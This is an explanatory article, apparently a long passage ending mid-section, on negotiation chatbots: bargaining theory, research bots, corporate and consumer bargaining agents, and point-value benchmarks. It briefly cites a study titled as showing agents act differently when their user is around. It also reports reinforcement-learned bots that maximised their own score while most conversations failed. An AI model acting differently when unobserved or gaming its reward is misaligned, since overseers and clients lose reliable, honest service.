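# Negotiation tasks for chatbots and the building of bots that bargain with people

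## What does it mean for a chatbot to bargain?

A negotiation chatbot, or bot, is a computer program that bargains in ordinary language. It exchanges messages with another party about the terms of a deal, such as a price, a start date, or who gets which goods, until both accept the same terms, one of them walks away, or time runs out. The bot may be a small network trained only for this task or a large language model working from written instructions. It bargains on behalf of its client, a person or firm, with its counterpart, a human or machine.

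Since 2017, universities and companies have trained and tested these bots mainly on small games in which each side has private point values for a set of items and the two must agree on how to divide them. The ideas in these games are much older than the bots and come from economics and from how business schools teach negotiation. The sale of a desk can introduce most of them.

### One price

A seller will take no less than $50 for the desk, and a buyer will pay no more than $80. Each limit is a reservation value, the worst deal a party should accept, because anything worse would leave them worse off than no deal. It usually depends on the party's alternatives. If a neighbour has already offered the seller $50, she has no reason to accept a stranger's $45.

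Suppose a seller will accept no less than $50 and a buyer will pay no more than $80. Any price between those limits is better for both than no deal. At $62, the seller gets $12 more than her minimum and the buyer pays $18 less than his maximum. These amounts are their surpluses, and they total $30. Changing the price within those limits changes how the two share the $30 but not the total. If the seller's minimum were $90, no price would suit both, and they should part without a deal, which negotiators call an impasse.

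Negotiations can also reach an impasse when there is a price both parties would accept. Neither party knows the other's limit, so each has a reason to exaggerate. A buyer who insists he has only $55 may get the desk for that price, or he may lose it because the seller insists she needs $70. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) examined 3.3 million negotiations on eBay's German site, where buyers can offer less than the listed price, and found that only 44% ended in a sale. It is hard to know how many of the others could have ended in a deal, because eBay's records do not contain anyone's reservation value. In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets both limits and can calculate exactly how much potential gain the parties missed.

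### A second issue

Suppose the buyer and seller must also agree on when the desk will be delivered. Each thing they must agree on is called an issue, so they now have two. Getting the desk today instead of next week is worth an extra $15 to the buyer. Delivering it today is $5 worth of trouble for the seller.

| Deal | Seller's surplus | Buyer's surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $62, next week | $12 | $18 | $30 |
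| $70, today | $15 | $25 | $40 |
| $56, today | $1 | $39 | $40 |

Both parties do better at $70 today than at $62 next week. The seller accepts the earlier date, which matters little to her, and the buyer pays $8 more in return. Their combined gain grows by $10.

A deal is Pareto optimal if no change can improve it for one party without making it worse for the other. The $62 deal fails that test as soon as same-day delivery is possible. The $70 deal passes. So does the $56 deal, which leaves the seller with a single dollar, and so Pareto optimality is no guarantee of fairness. (Researchers who want a benchmark for both often use the Nash product, the two surpluses multiplied together.)

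People often miss such trades. Gratch, DeVault and colleagues (2015), in *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans*, had pairs of strangers divide three crates of records, two lamps and a painting, which can be split 24 ways. One player valued the records most and the painting a little, while the other valued the lamps most and the painting not at all. The division with the highest combined value gives the second player both lamps and the first player everything else. But 73% of those who bargained with another person favoured splitting the objects three and three. One objected that "me walking away with two things and you walking away with four" would not work, though that was the most efficient deal. The second player, for whom the painting was worthless, took it 83% of the time. Negotiation teachers call the underlying mistake the fixed-pie bias, the assumption that whatever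 one side gains the other must lose.

### Against a person, or for one

A bot can bargain against a person, its counterpart, as when a shop's bot haggles with a customer. It can also bargain for a person, its client, as when the customer sends a bot to get the shop's price down. The same software could be used in both cases, but the risks differ.

A shop's bot that bargains well leaves the customer worse off, because every dollar it gains on the price reduces the customer's surplus. It may gain some of those dollars through pressure or misleading claims. A bot that bargains for a client may instead harm the client by conceding too much, revealing the client's reservation value, or accepting terms the client would have refused. The client also takes part in the conversation only through the bot. In the experiments of *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), the bot's instructions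 state that it represents a named user, include that user's private information, and restrict it to a fixed list of negotiable terms. They also provide a space for private reasoning, which the researchers log and the user never receives.

If both sides send bots, each person has one bot bargaining for them and another against them. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) noted that few studies had looked systematically at bargaining between consumers' bots and businesses' bots. A bot can also play the counterpart so that a student can practise, a use common in the early research.

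### Programs that exchanged codes

Most bots today run on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write a reply to almost any message. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward: the program tries different moves, and the training makes the ones that earned more points more likely. Self-play is training in which a bot practises against a copy or an earlier version of itself. (Some authors use the word more loosely. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) a "self-play" negotiation is simply one in which the same model plays both buyer and seller.)

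Most earlier bargaining programs exchanged coded offers rather than ordinary language. Their designers gave each program a list of issues and a private table of values. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) explains that, under the usual rules, a program can only accept the last proposal, make another, or end the negotiation.

A simple program of this kind needs little more than a rule for how fast to give way. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, still use one for the plainest of the nine negotiators in their simulated freight market. Without one small adjustment, a seller's version accepts any price above

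$$F + (A - F)\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where *F* is the reservation value, *A* is the price the seller hopes for, *t* is the current turn and *T* the last one. Take a desk seller with a minimum of $50, hopes of $90 and ten turns. With γ at 1 the threshold falls steadily and stands at $70 by the fifth turn. With γ at 2 it has already dropped to $60. In both cases it reaches $50 at the end.

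Such programs compete mainly in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which has run since 2010. It began with 7 participants and has had more than 850 in all, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. Success there may be a poorer measure of general bargaining ability than one would hope. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues report that a strategy named MiCRO, which neither learns nor models its opponent, outperformed the strongest entries from four years of the competition by exploiting regularities in the standard problems.

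Programs built on game theory have had trouble negotiating with people. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) describes a program that played one side of a fishing dispute between Canada and Spain. It followed an equilibrium strategy, which is the best plan if the other side also plays perfectly. This gave it no reason to change its proposals over time, so it never compromised. The human negotiators became frustrated and often ended with no agreement. The program did better once the researchers let it open with a more ambitious demand and settle for somewhat less than the theory prescribed. Pairs that included the revised program also earned more in total than pairs of people did, because the program always proposed Pareto optimal deals, while people frequently agreed on worse ones.

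### The first ones that talked

The programs in Kraus's line of work had people choose from menus or write in a restricted language. *NegoChat* (Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2014) describes a program of the same name that let people type freely, and presents it as the first successful chat-based negotiator. The program played a job candidate, and a person played the employer. They had half an hour to agree on salary, job description, company car, pension, promotion and working hours, with 1,296 possible contracts.

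NegoChat bargained in codes, which it translated to and from ordinary sentences. If the employer typed that the salary was acceptable provided the candidate worked ten hours a day, the software turned the sentence into two codes, one accepting the salary and one offering ten hours. The strategy component then chose a coded reply, and the software looked for a sentence with that meaning among those it had stored from earlier conversations. Some replies therefore contained the original typing mistakes.

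The researchers had first tried attaching the translator to an older program, but this was not enough, because that program proposed complete contracts, while people in a chat settle one issue before going on to the next. NegoChat therefore raised issues one at a time, in the order people usually discuss them, starting with salary. If it ran out of acceptable options, it reopened the last issue agreed. In a test with 46 people, most of them university students in Israel, it got better contracts than the older program in less time, though it interpreted only 54% of their sentences entirely correctly. It could not handle some questions, such as what work experience the candidate had.

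The people who faced NegoChat scored lower than those who faced the older program. Kraus, one of its builders, accepts that NegoChat succeeded partly by leaving them with lower scores, but argues that this is not a fault in a program meant to maximise its own score. That position is reasonable for a bot that bargains against people, but it also shows why they might object. The participants also did not know that they were dealing with a machine.

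*Toward Natural Turn-Taking in a Virtual Human Negotiation Agent* (DeVault, Mell and Gratch, 2015) reversed this arrangement the next year. It introduced an animated negotiator, named Sam in its male version, that spoke aloud and divided records, lamps and a painting with 30 visitors. The visitors were told that a computer controlled it, but two people in another room chose its lines and gestures, while software produced the voice and animation. The experiment is therefore evidence about what a talking bot would need, not what a bot could do in 2015. Such a bot would need many sentences. The operators had 11,487 to choose from, most of them different ways of proposing who gets which of six objects. The operators were still slow, and Sam took 1.7 seconds on average to respond, compared with about 0.7 seconds between people face to face.

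In 2017 researchers at Facebook instead trained a bot to bargain in free text, using examples of human negotiations. Work on bots that exchange coded offers has since moved towards language too. ANAC held a pilot contest between programs and people in 2025. In August 2026 it concluded the first full edition of a league in which the opponent is, according to ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), "a human counterpart who argues back".

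### What words add

A program limited to codes can propose $60 and next week, but it cannot point out a scratch on the desk or ask why the seller is in no hurry. Words also let a party be vague. "Somewhere in the sixties" sounds like progress but commits nobody to a price. One message can also serve several purposes. "Could you come down a bit if I picked it up today?" is a question, a tentative offer, and a hint that the buyer has transport, and the bot has to work out which of these to answer. If it takes "I could live with 62 if you deliver" as an unconditional yes to $62, the two sides will have different deals in mind.

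*Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether talking changes the result of a negotiation between people. Buyers and sellers negotiated over a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller, once by typing only numbers and once, with a new partner, by talking over an audio link. The average price was about the same in both, just under $230,000. But 97.2% of the spoken negotiations ended in a deal, against 90.0% of the numerical ones, and they took 6.5 minutes and about 6 new offers, compared with 9.5 minutes and 18 offers. Prices also varied much less when people talked, with a standard deviation of $3,100 against $10,400. Price was the only issue, so there was nothing to trade, and talking favoured neither side on average, but it seems to have helped people agree on a price near the middle of the range.

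Typed messages also seem to help people reach deals on eBay. In May 2016, eBay Germany began letting people who bargained on its website attach a short message to an offer, while buyers on the phone app still could not. Comparing the two groups, Backus and colleagues estimate that messages cut the rate of failed negotiations by 14% among those who used them, though only about 6% of negotiations by website buyers included a message. The effect grew over the first four weeks, apparently because regular sellers were learning what to write.

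The effect of words is less clear for language models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reran simulated supply-chain negotiations without messages, so that the bots exchanged only numbers. Models from different companies still differed in how buyer and seller shared the surplus. Messages reduced the buyer's advantage with some OpenAI models and increased it with some of Google's Gemini models.

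A buyer who can use words can lie, for example by saying he has only $55, while a low opening offer can mislead without asserting anything. Gratch and colleagues describe a subtler lie, in which the player who has no use for the worthless painting claims to want it badly, then gives it up in return for something of real value. Even parties who don't lie outright often hide what they want for fear that the other side will exploit it. DeVault and colleagues see this as one reason so many negotiators miss deals that would have been better for both sides, since such deals depend on each side finding out what the other cares about.

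## Why do companies build bots that negotiate?

Facebook researchers trained a bargaining bot in 2017 because they wanted a machine to learn a hard kind of conversation, and the outcome of a negotiation can be scored. Companies now build such bots to take over negotiations from people. A big retailer has thousands of supplier contracts too small to justify an employee's time, and some people will pay for software that negotiates with the phone company for them.

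### A conversation with a score

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) treats negotiation as a problem of both language and reasoning. A bot has to decide what to propose and then find the words for it. Other chatbot tasks of the period tended to test only one of these skills. Small-talk bots needed a wide range of language but had no goal, and researchers struggled to grade them because almost any message has many reasonable replies. Restaurant-booking bots had a goal, but they could reach it by asking about the food, price and location in turn, as if filling in a form.

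Bargaining over items with point values makes bots easy to grade. A bot that gets 8 points out of 10 has done better than one that gets 6, and nobody has to read the conversation to judge. In *Deal of No Deal?*, a talk on the same work, Lewis gave further reasons for using negotiation. Each side has an incentive to withhold information, so no simple recipe works as it does for booking a table. Lewis also argued that the adversarial element means the task can't be "solved". The easy grading depends on an experimenter assigning the points, which doesn't happen when people negotiate over a real car or salary.

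The negotiation task that Facebook's researchers used originated in teaching. They based it on the game with records, lamps and a painting that DeVault and colleagues had used. Lewis suggested that practice with bots might help the many people who find negotiating hard and awkward.

Facebook also had a product in mind. Its 2017 announcement opened with everyday disputes, such as which television channel to watch, and presented the research as a step towards "a personalized digital assistant". In *Chatbots learn how to negotiate and drive a hard bargain*, Reynolds (2017) reported Lewis's idea that such assistants could sort out calendar clashes, or negotiate with several others at once to book a holiday. Nine years later the company, now called Meta, launched an assistant meant for such errands.

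### Contracts too small to haggle over

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and around 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiating. According to *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Harvard Business Review, 2022), by Remko Van Hoek and three co-authors, hiring more people to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost more than it brought in. For example, a 1.5% discount on a $40,000 contract saves $600, and a few days of an employee's time could easily cost more.

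Walmart licensed a bot from Pactum, which sells negotiation software, in 2019 and tried it in Canada for three months in early 2021. The trial covered only things Walmart uses in its own shops, such as carts and fleet services. The bot mainly asked suppliers to wait longer for payment or to give a discount for early payment. In return, it could offer 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart ended a contract, which Walmart otherwise had the right to do at once and without giving a reason. Both sides can gain from this trade, since a small supplier may care more about notice than Walmart does.

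This bot had little freedom in what it wrote. Walmart's buyers supplied scenarios for structured scripts, and the scripts led suppliers through the negotiation at their own pace. Some suppliers disliked being unable to go back to an earlier step. (NegoChat, seven years before, could at least reopen an issue.)

Of the roughly 100 suppliers Walmart invited to its pilot, 89 took part, and the bot reached a deal with 64% of those 89, or about 57. Walmart had estimated that the project would pay for itself at a deal rate of 20%. The average negotiation took 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% on average and lengthened its payment terms to an average of 35 days. It then revised the scripts and used the bot in the United States, Chile and South Africa, where the overall deal rate rose to 68% and the average saving to 3%. Some later accounts overstate the pilot's results. For example, Talking Logistics'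 *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) applies the 64% to all the invited suppliers instead of those that took part.

These figures come from the client, Walmart, and Michael DeWitt, who co-wrote the article, had revived the project there. According to the article, 83% of the suppliers Walmart interviewed found the bot easy to use, but it interviewed only suppliers who had reached a deal.

PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telephone company Vodafone were running negotiation bots at scale and signing binding contracts through them. Companies differ in how much they let the bots do. Revilla and Saenz, in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, describe a gradual move from bots that assist employees to bots that close deals alone within fixed limits. Their example of the last stage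 is Walmart, which lets a bot negotiate restocking orders for cheap goods it buys often.

Most other recent figures come from vendors. Pactum's *Capture savings*, a sales page, recommends a first trial of around 150 negotiations and promises that anything outside the buyer's limits will go to their staff. In September, Vertice (2026) launched Ana, a bot for software purchases, and claimed it had already negotiated $500 million of spending in more than 4,000 negotiations. That averages around $125,000 each, so at least some of these bots now handle contracts that a person might have found time for. But the $500 million is the total spending under negotiation, which doesn't show how much Ana saved.

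Independent reporting is more cautious. In *Agents Learn to Haggle Prices with Software Vendors*, Holmes and McLaughlin describe how the data company Cribl uses a bot from the procurement firm Zip to read its software contracts and spot where it may be overpaying. They add that AI agents in general still get mixed results, which depend on how much help the customer gets from the vendor.

### Assistants that haggle for their users

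Meta launched its assistant, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that Muse can negotiate for its users, such as by selling a car for more or lowering a bill. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that it has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month.

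Bell (2026), in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*, reported that paying users have been able to have Muse phone businesses and wait on hold since November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, described internal posts showing that human contractors had quietly placed some of the calls.

Meta says that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse agent in the first month and a half, and that shopping is the most common use. The figure does not measure how many people haggle with it. Evidence about savings is still anecdotal. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, who gave Muse access to his email. Muse found that a shop had cut the price of some shirts he had just bought for about $70. The shop refused to match the lower price,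 so Muse suggested how to ask for a one-time exception, and Lindsey got $54.11 back. He later had Muse cancel one subscription by phone and bargain down another, which saved about $500 a year.

Smaller companies sell narrower services. The car-shopping company CarEdge charges $40 for a month's use of a bot that haggles with dealers, Fortune (2025) reported. The bot writes from anonymous email addresses and phone numbers, which protects the buyer's privacy and may keep dealers from guessing what the buyer can afford. Pine's *How AI Agents Handle Bill Negotiation, Disputes, and Cancellations in 2026* (2026) advertises a bot that phones companies to lower bills and dispute charges. Nash is a plug-in that lets ChatGPT or Claude haggle with online shops. Its maker, Pier39, says it works with about 25,000 of them.

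Bots for negotiating pay seem to do less. NegotiatorX drafts requests for raises, lower rent and lower medical bills, but its users must approve every message before it is sent. The largest AI companies other than Meta have put less emphasis on household errands. *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, August 2026) described the assistants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as mainly for office work.

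A business can also refuse to deal with a bot. Pine's *When Companies Refuse to Talk to Your AI* (2026) admits that some customer service staff recognise an AI voice, say "we don't speak to computers" and hang up. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Le Recul's *Meta Muse* (2026) reported that Amazon barred Meta's Muse from its shop within three weeks of the launch, while the travel company Expedia chose to work with it.

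### Coaches and mediators

When a company hangs up on Pine's bot, the software can coach the client instead, by writing a script with counter-arguments for them to use in person. Jared Curhan of MIT and Jonathan Gratch, whose experiment with the crates of records appeared earlier, sort such roles by where the AI sits. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* summarises their scheme. An AI in front of its client makes and answers offers, one beside the client gives advice, one behind supports the client's team, and one between the parties mediates.

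The same product can advise a person or bargain on their behalf. Muse advised Lindsey on what to write to the shirt shop, but handled the bargaining over the subscription itself. The difference matters most when the software makes a mistake, because a client can ignore bad advice but may be stuck with a bad deal. Practice carries even less risk, since a student who gives away too much to a bot loses only points. According to MIT Sloan's summary, wider access to practice and feedback holds great promise, and uses that complement human judgment are preferable to those that replace it.

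A mediating bot could help with the problem DeVault and colleagues described, that people miss good deals because they are afraid to reveal what they want. The desk's buyer could tell the bot in confidence that same-day delivery is worth $15 to him, and the seller could tell it that same-day delivery costs her only $5. The bot could then suggest a price of $70 with delivery today, without revealing either figure. But both would have to trust it a great deal, because it might also have the lowest price she would accept, $50, and the highest he would pay, $80. A mediator that favoured one of them could move the price almost anywhere between those limits.

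### Who gets the money?

Nibble, a startup founded in 2020, supplies online shops with a bot that haggles with customers, in return for 2% of each sale. According to Fortune (2024), its founders say that a shop clearing its stock can adjust its offer to each buyer instead of giving everybody a discount. They also say that customers are more inclined to buy expensive items when they feel they are getting a deal, even if the discount is small.

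To see how this could affect customers, suppose a shop has three desks, each worth $50 to it, and three shoppers who will pay at most $80, $70 and $60. The shop's bot can get any of them to pay within $2 of their maximum, but it never charges more than the list price.

| How the shop sells | Prices paid | Shop's surplus | Shoppers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $70 | $70, $70, no sale | $40 | $10 | $50 |
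| Fixed price of $60 | $60, $60, $60 | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| Bot, list price $70 | $70, $68, $58 | $46 | $14 | $60 |
| Bot, list price $80 | $78, $68, $58 | $54 | $6 | $60 |

Compared with a fixed price of $70, the bot creates value because it sells the third desk. If the list price stays at $70, no shopper is worse off. But a shop that expects to haggle has a reason to raise its list price first, and at $80 the shop takes nearly all of the value. A shopper who doesn't realise that the price is negotiable then pays the full $80 or leaves. Shoppers do best with a fixed price of $60, which sells just as many desks. The example probably exaggerates the danger, because no real bot can judge a shopper's limit this well and competition from other shops would hold the list price down, but it shows why a bot can increase sales and still leave buyers worse off.

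One remedy would be for shoppers to use their own bots, and Meta now supplies bots to both shoppers and businesses. Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026) claims that more than one million businesses already use its Business Agent, which answers customers on WhatsApp and Messenger and "closes sales", though its listed features do not include haggling. LaMontagne points out in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that companies are now making the design decisions that determine whose interests a shopping agent puts first. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* announces a project with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab to build an agent that is "loyal by design" to the consumer.

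Even a loyal bot may not help everyone equally. *AI could rebalance power between people and the services they use* (Stafford, 2026) reports on research suggesting that personal agents could help people who feel overwhelmed by tasks such as paying energy bills. But BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI shopping bots* summarises an experiment by researchers from Chicago and Michigan in which results varied widely and depended mostly on how well people could instruct their bots. If so, the people who most need help could get the least, unless the bots become much easier to instruct.

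Walmart's gains may also come at its suppliers' expense. If Walmart saves 3% on goods it would have bought anyway, the supplier receives 3% less, and the saving creates no new value. Paying later can even destroy value. Suppose Walmart pays a $100,000 bill after 35 days instead of 10. If it can borrow at 5% a year, the extra 25 days are worth about $340 to it, but a small supplier that borrows at 12% loses about $820, so the delay alone causes a net loss of about $480. The whole deal creates value only if the longer notice period is worth at least $480 more to the supplier than it costs Walmart, and the article gives no figure for either. The clearest new value is the time that Walmart's buyers save.

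Suppliers who accepted presumably preferred the deal to their alternatives, but a small firm's alternative may have been to risk losing a very large customer. Walmart has found that 75% of its vendors prefer negotiating with the bot, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*. These vendors may well like the convenience and still get worse terms. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* notes that firms hoping to become suppliers often suspect buyers of using automated negotiations only to push down existing suppliers' prices, which would leave newcomers with no real chance of the business.

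For many everyday purchases, buyers may be better off with a posted price. It takes no time, is easy to compare with other sellers' prices, and is the same for good and poor negotiators. Buyers also don't have to share personal information, whereas Muse could find Lindsey's refund only because it was reading his email. The Daily AI Show's *The Invisible Discount Conundrum* predicts that once personal agents haggle over everything, people with the best ones will save money everywhere and people without them will keep paying the posted price.

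Early users' savings may not last either. A phone company can afford discounts for those who complain because most customers never call. If bots called for every customer, the company would probably stop giving the discount or raise its standard price to cover it.

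## How is a task with point values built and scored?

In the game that Lewis and colleagues built at Facebook in 2017, two players see the same pile of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player also sees how many points each type of item is worth to them, but not to the other player. They exchange typed messages until they agree who gets what. Researchers who built later tasks mostly kept the private point values and changed the rest, often because the 2017 game left out some part of real negotiations.

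### The rules of the 2017 game

The researchers explain only some of their rules, but it is not hard to see what each one prevents.

The pile is small enough for a computer to check every way of dividing it. For example, if the pile has three books, three hats and a ball, one player can get zero to three books, zero to three hats, and zero or one ball, and the other player gets the rest. That allows 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 divisions, so researchers can compare any deal with the 31 that the players did not choose.

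The whole pile is worth 10 points to each player, so their scores can be compared. If it were worth 30 to one player and 5 to the other, a score of 5 would be poor for the first and perfect for the second.

Every kind of object must be worth something to at least one player, and some objects must be worth something to both. Without the second rule, one player might value only the books and the other only the hats and balls, so both could score 10 and they would have nothing to bargain over. The values are private because players who could see both lists could find a good division by arithmetic, with little need to talk.

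After 10 turns, the players may end the game without a deal, and both then score 0. This lets a deadlocked pair stop, while the wait prevents anyone from quitting at the first disagreement. The score of 0 is also each side's reservation value, so a player who cares only about points should accept even a one-point deal rather than walk away.

At the end, each player reports the deal separately, and both score 0 if their reports differ. A player therefore gains nothing by claiming an extra hat the other never conceded. A bot that writes fluent messages but loses track of what it agreed to also can't do well.

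Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations between people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In 80.1% of them, both players reported the same deal. The average score was 6.0, and 76.9% of the agreed deals were Pareto optimal. These figures are the human baseline, but probably not a demanding one. The workers earned 15 cents per conversation and a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score, so a player who improved a deal from 5 points to 7 apparently earned nothing extra. The 80.1% figure also doesn't distinguish pairs who refused to compromise from pairs who misunderstood each other, since both count as having no agreement.

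### One division out of 32

In one published conversation, a person and a bot had three books, three hats and a ball to divide. A book was worth 2 points to the person, and a hat and the ball 1 each. For the bot, a hat was worth 2, and a book and the ball 1 each. If the person gets *b* books, *h* hats and *l* balls, and the bot gets the rest, their scores are

$$\text{person} = 2b + h + l \qquad\qquad \text{bot} = 10 - b - 2h - l$$

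The two scores add up to 10 + *b* − *h*. The total is therefore largest when the person gets every book and no hats, and it makes no difference to the total who gets the ball. Six of the 32 divisions show how the usual measures differ:

| Person gets | Bot gets | Person's points | Bot's points | Total | Nash product | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 book, 2 hats, ball | 2 books, 1 hat | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 | No |
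| 2 books, ball | 1 book, 3 hats | 5 | 7 | 12 | 35 | No |
| 2 books | 1 book, 3 hats, ball | 4 | 8 | 12 | 32 | Yes |
| 3 books | 3 hats, ball | 6 | 7 | 13 | 42 | Yes |
| 3 books, ball | 3 hats | 7 | 6 | 13 | 42 | Yes |
| Everything | Nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Yes |

Both sides can score higher than they do with the mixed split in the first row, even though that split looks fair because each side gets some of what it likes and the scores are nearly equal. If the person takes all the books and the bot takes all the hats and the ball, the person gets 6 instead of 5 and the bot gets 7 instead of 4. Seven other divisions also give at least one side a higher score than the mixed split without lowering the other's.

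Walking away is worth 0 here, so each side's surplus is its points, and the Nash product is one score times the other. The largest product is 42, which the person and the bot reached by splitting the pile 6 points to 7. Giving the ball to the person would also have produced 42, so the product alone can't show which of the two splits is fairer.

Multiplying the two sides' points has two advantages over adding them. First, changing the scale of one side's points doesn't change which divisions score highest. If the researchers counted each of the bot's points as ten, the division with the largest total would give the bot everything, although nobody's preferences had changed. Every Nash product would be ten times larger, so the same two divisions would still have the highest product. Second, a deal that leaves one side with nothing has a product of 0, however much the other side gets.

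Pareto optimality is a weaker test. Eight of the 32 divisions pass it, including the two in which one side takes the whole pile. The 5–7 split fails because the person could have had 6 points without the bot losing any. The 4–8 split passes, even though it has a lower Nash product than the 5–7 split.

The conversation shows how a pair can find a better trade without seeing each other's values. Both sides began by asking for the books and the hats. The bot then offered one book and the ball, which would have given the person 3 points and left the bot with 8. The person offered to give up everything else for all the books, and the bot accepted. This deal gave the bot one point less than its own offer would have, and the person three more.

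### Televisions and firewood

Players in the 2017 game have little to say beyond making offers, because items such as hats have no colour or condition and nobody needs them for anything. To get richer conversations, He, Chen and colleagues had people play the buyer and seller in 1,402 advertisements from Craigslist, a website for second-hand goods (*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, 2018). Their collection, CraigslistBargain, contains 6,682 conversations, with about twice as many words per turn as those from the 2017 game.

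Both players see the listed price. The buyer also gets a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it. The score depends only on the final price:

$$\text{buyer's score} = \frac{m - \text{price}}{m - \text{target}}$$

where *m* is halfway between the listed price and the target. The seller's score is the same number with the opposite sign. One buyer had a target of $192 for a ten-year-old television listed at $275, which puts the midpoint at $233.50. The two settled on $225, so the buyer scored about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2. The seller had also agreed to deliver the television, but that had no effect on either score.

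The target is only a goal, and neither side has a reservation value, so researchers can't tell which failed negotiations were missed deals. The same is true of negotiations on eBay. Pareto optimality isn't a useful measure either, because any change in price helps one side at the other's expense.

He and colleagues also showed that a bot's own points can be misleading. They used reinforcement learning to train two bots to maximise this score, then had people on Mechanical Turk bargain with them. Both bots got a perfect 1.00 in the deals they made, but only 31% of one bot's conversations and 22% of the other's ended in a deal. If a failed negotiation counts as −1, as it did in training, the bots averaged about −0.38 and −0.56, while people averaged about −0.15. A bot with a hand-written rule for splitting the difference had the best average, about −0.08.

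Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *CaSiNo*, found that the earlier task with books and hats led people to exchange offers and say little else, while the side offers in the Craigslist task made performance hard to score. Their own task keeps a fixed list of goods. Two players act as campers and divide three packages of food, three of water and three of firewood. Each player's favourite is worth 5 points a package, the next 4 and the last 3. Before they start, the players think up reasons for their preferences, such as a long hike or a bonfire with friends. If either player walks away, both get 5 points.

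When both players rank the goods in the same order, their scores always add up to 36. When the rankings differ, the largest possible total is 39 or 42. Researchers can therefore compare pairs who had a lot to gain from trading and pairs who had little or nothing to gain. Each point was worth about 8 cents, which gave the players more reason to care about points than Facebook's players had.

In one conversation, a runner who most wanted water met a camper who most wanted food and didn't drink much water. The runner took all the water and one package of food, and the camper took the remaining food and all the firewood. They scored 19 and 22, for a total of 41. If the runner had given up that package of food, the total would have been 42, but the scores would have been 15 and 27. The Nash product, which multiplies the two scores after subtracting the 5 points each player gets for walking away,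 is 14 × 17 = 238 for their deal and 10 × 22 = 220 for the alternative. Their deal was slightly worse by total points, but most people would probably call it the better one.

### Job contracts

Other researchers use negotiations over a job offer, where a table gives the points for each option on each issue. The recruiter and the candidate usually want opposite things on salary, but they may prefer the same office without knowing it.

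The job interview in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) has five issues: salary, weekly days off, city, company and position. The two sides' interests always conflict on salary and days off. The researchers draw each side's values for the other three issues at random, so the two sides' interests there may match or conflict. There are 12,288 possible contracts, compared with 32 divisions in the books-and-hats example. The value of a position also depends on the company, so a bot can't choose the best option on each issue separately.

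*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses similar payoff tables for settings such as a landlord and tenant agreeing on rent. Some of its games include an issue on which both sides want the same thing, and others allow a trade like the one over the desk's delivery date. In all of them, the whole negotiation is worth 0 if the two sides fail to agree on even one issue.

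Davidson and colleagues report the average payoff both over all games and over only those that ended in agreement. The choice can change which model looks better. In games with one issue on which both sides wanted the same thing, copies of Google's chat-bison earned 92% of the maximum when they agreed, while copies of Anthropic's Claude 2 earned 61%. But chat-bison agreed in only 46% of games and Claude 2 in 75%, so Claude 2 was slightly ahead over all games, with 46% of the maximum against 44%.

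The agreement rate can depend heavily on how "agreed" is defined. Before every message, the bots wrote a private note listing the terms they would accept. The researchers counted a soft agreement if the two bots' notes matched, and a hard agreement if both bots had also used a set phrase to confirm the deal. Across all its games against itself, Claude 2 reached a soft agreement in 61% and a hard one in 26%. The researchers could also use the notes to check whether a bot's offers were consistent with the terms it had privately called acceptable.

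A deal rate depends on the rules of the conversation as well as on the bots. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-chat-latest, negotiate a job contract. When the limit was five messages in total, 99% of the negotiations ended in a deal. When the limit was four to six minutes, and each message used up the time it would take to say aloud, only 4% did. The points were the same, and the bots in the timed negotiations exchanged an average of 6.7 messages, more than they needed under the five-message limit. They knew the total time but had no clock. When each message came with the time remaining, the rate rose to 32%. The 4% rate therefore mainly reflects the model's difficulty with the deadline, rather than an inability to bargain.

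### Six parties and a veto

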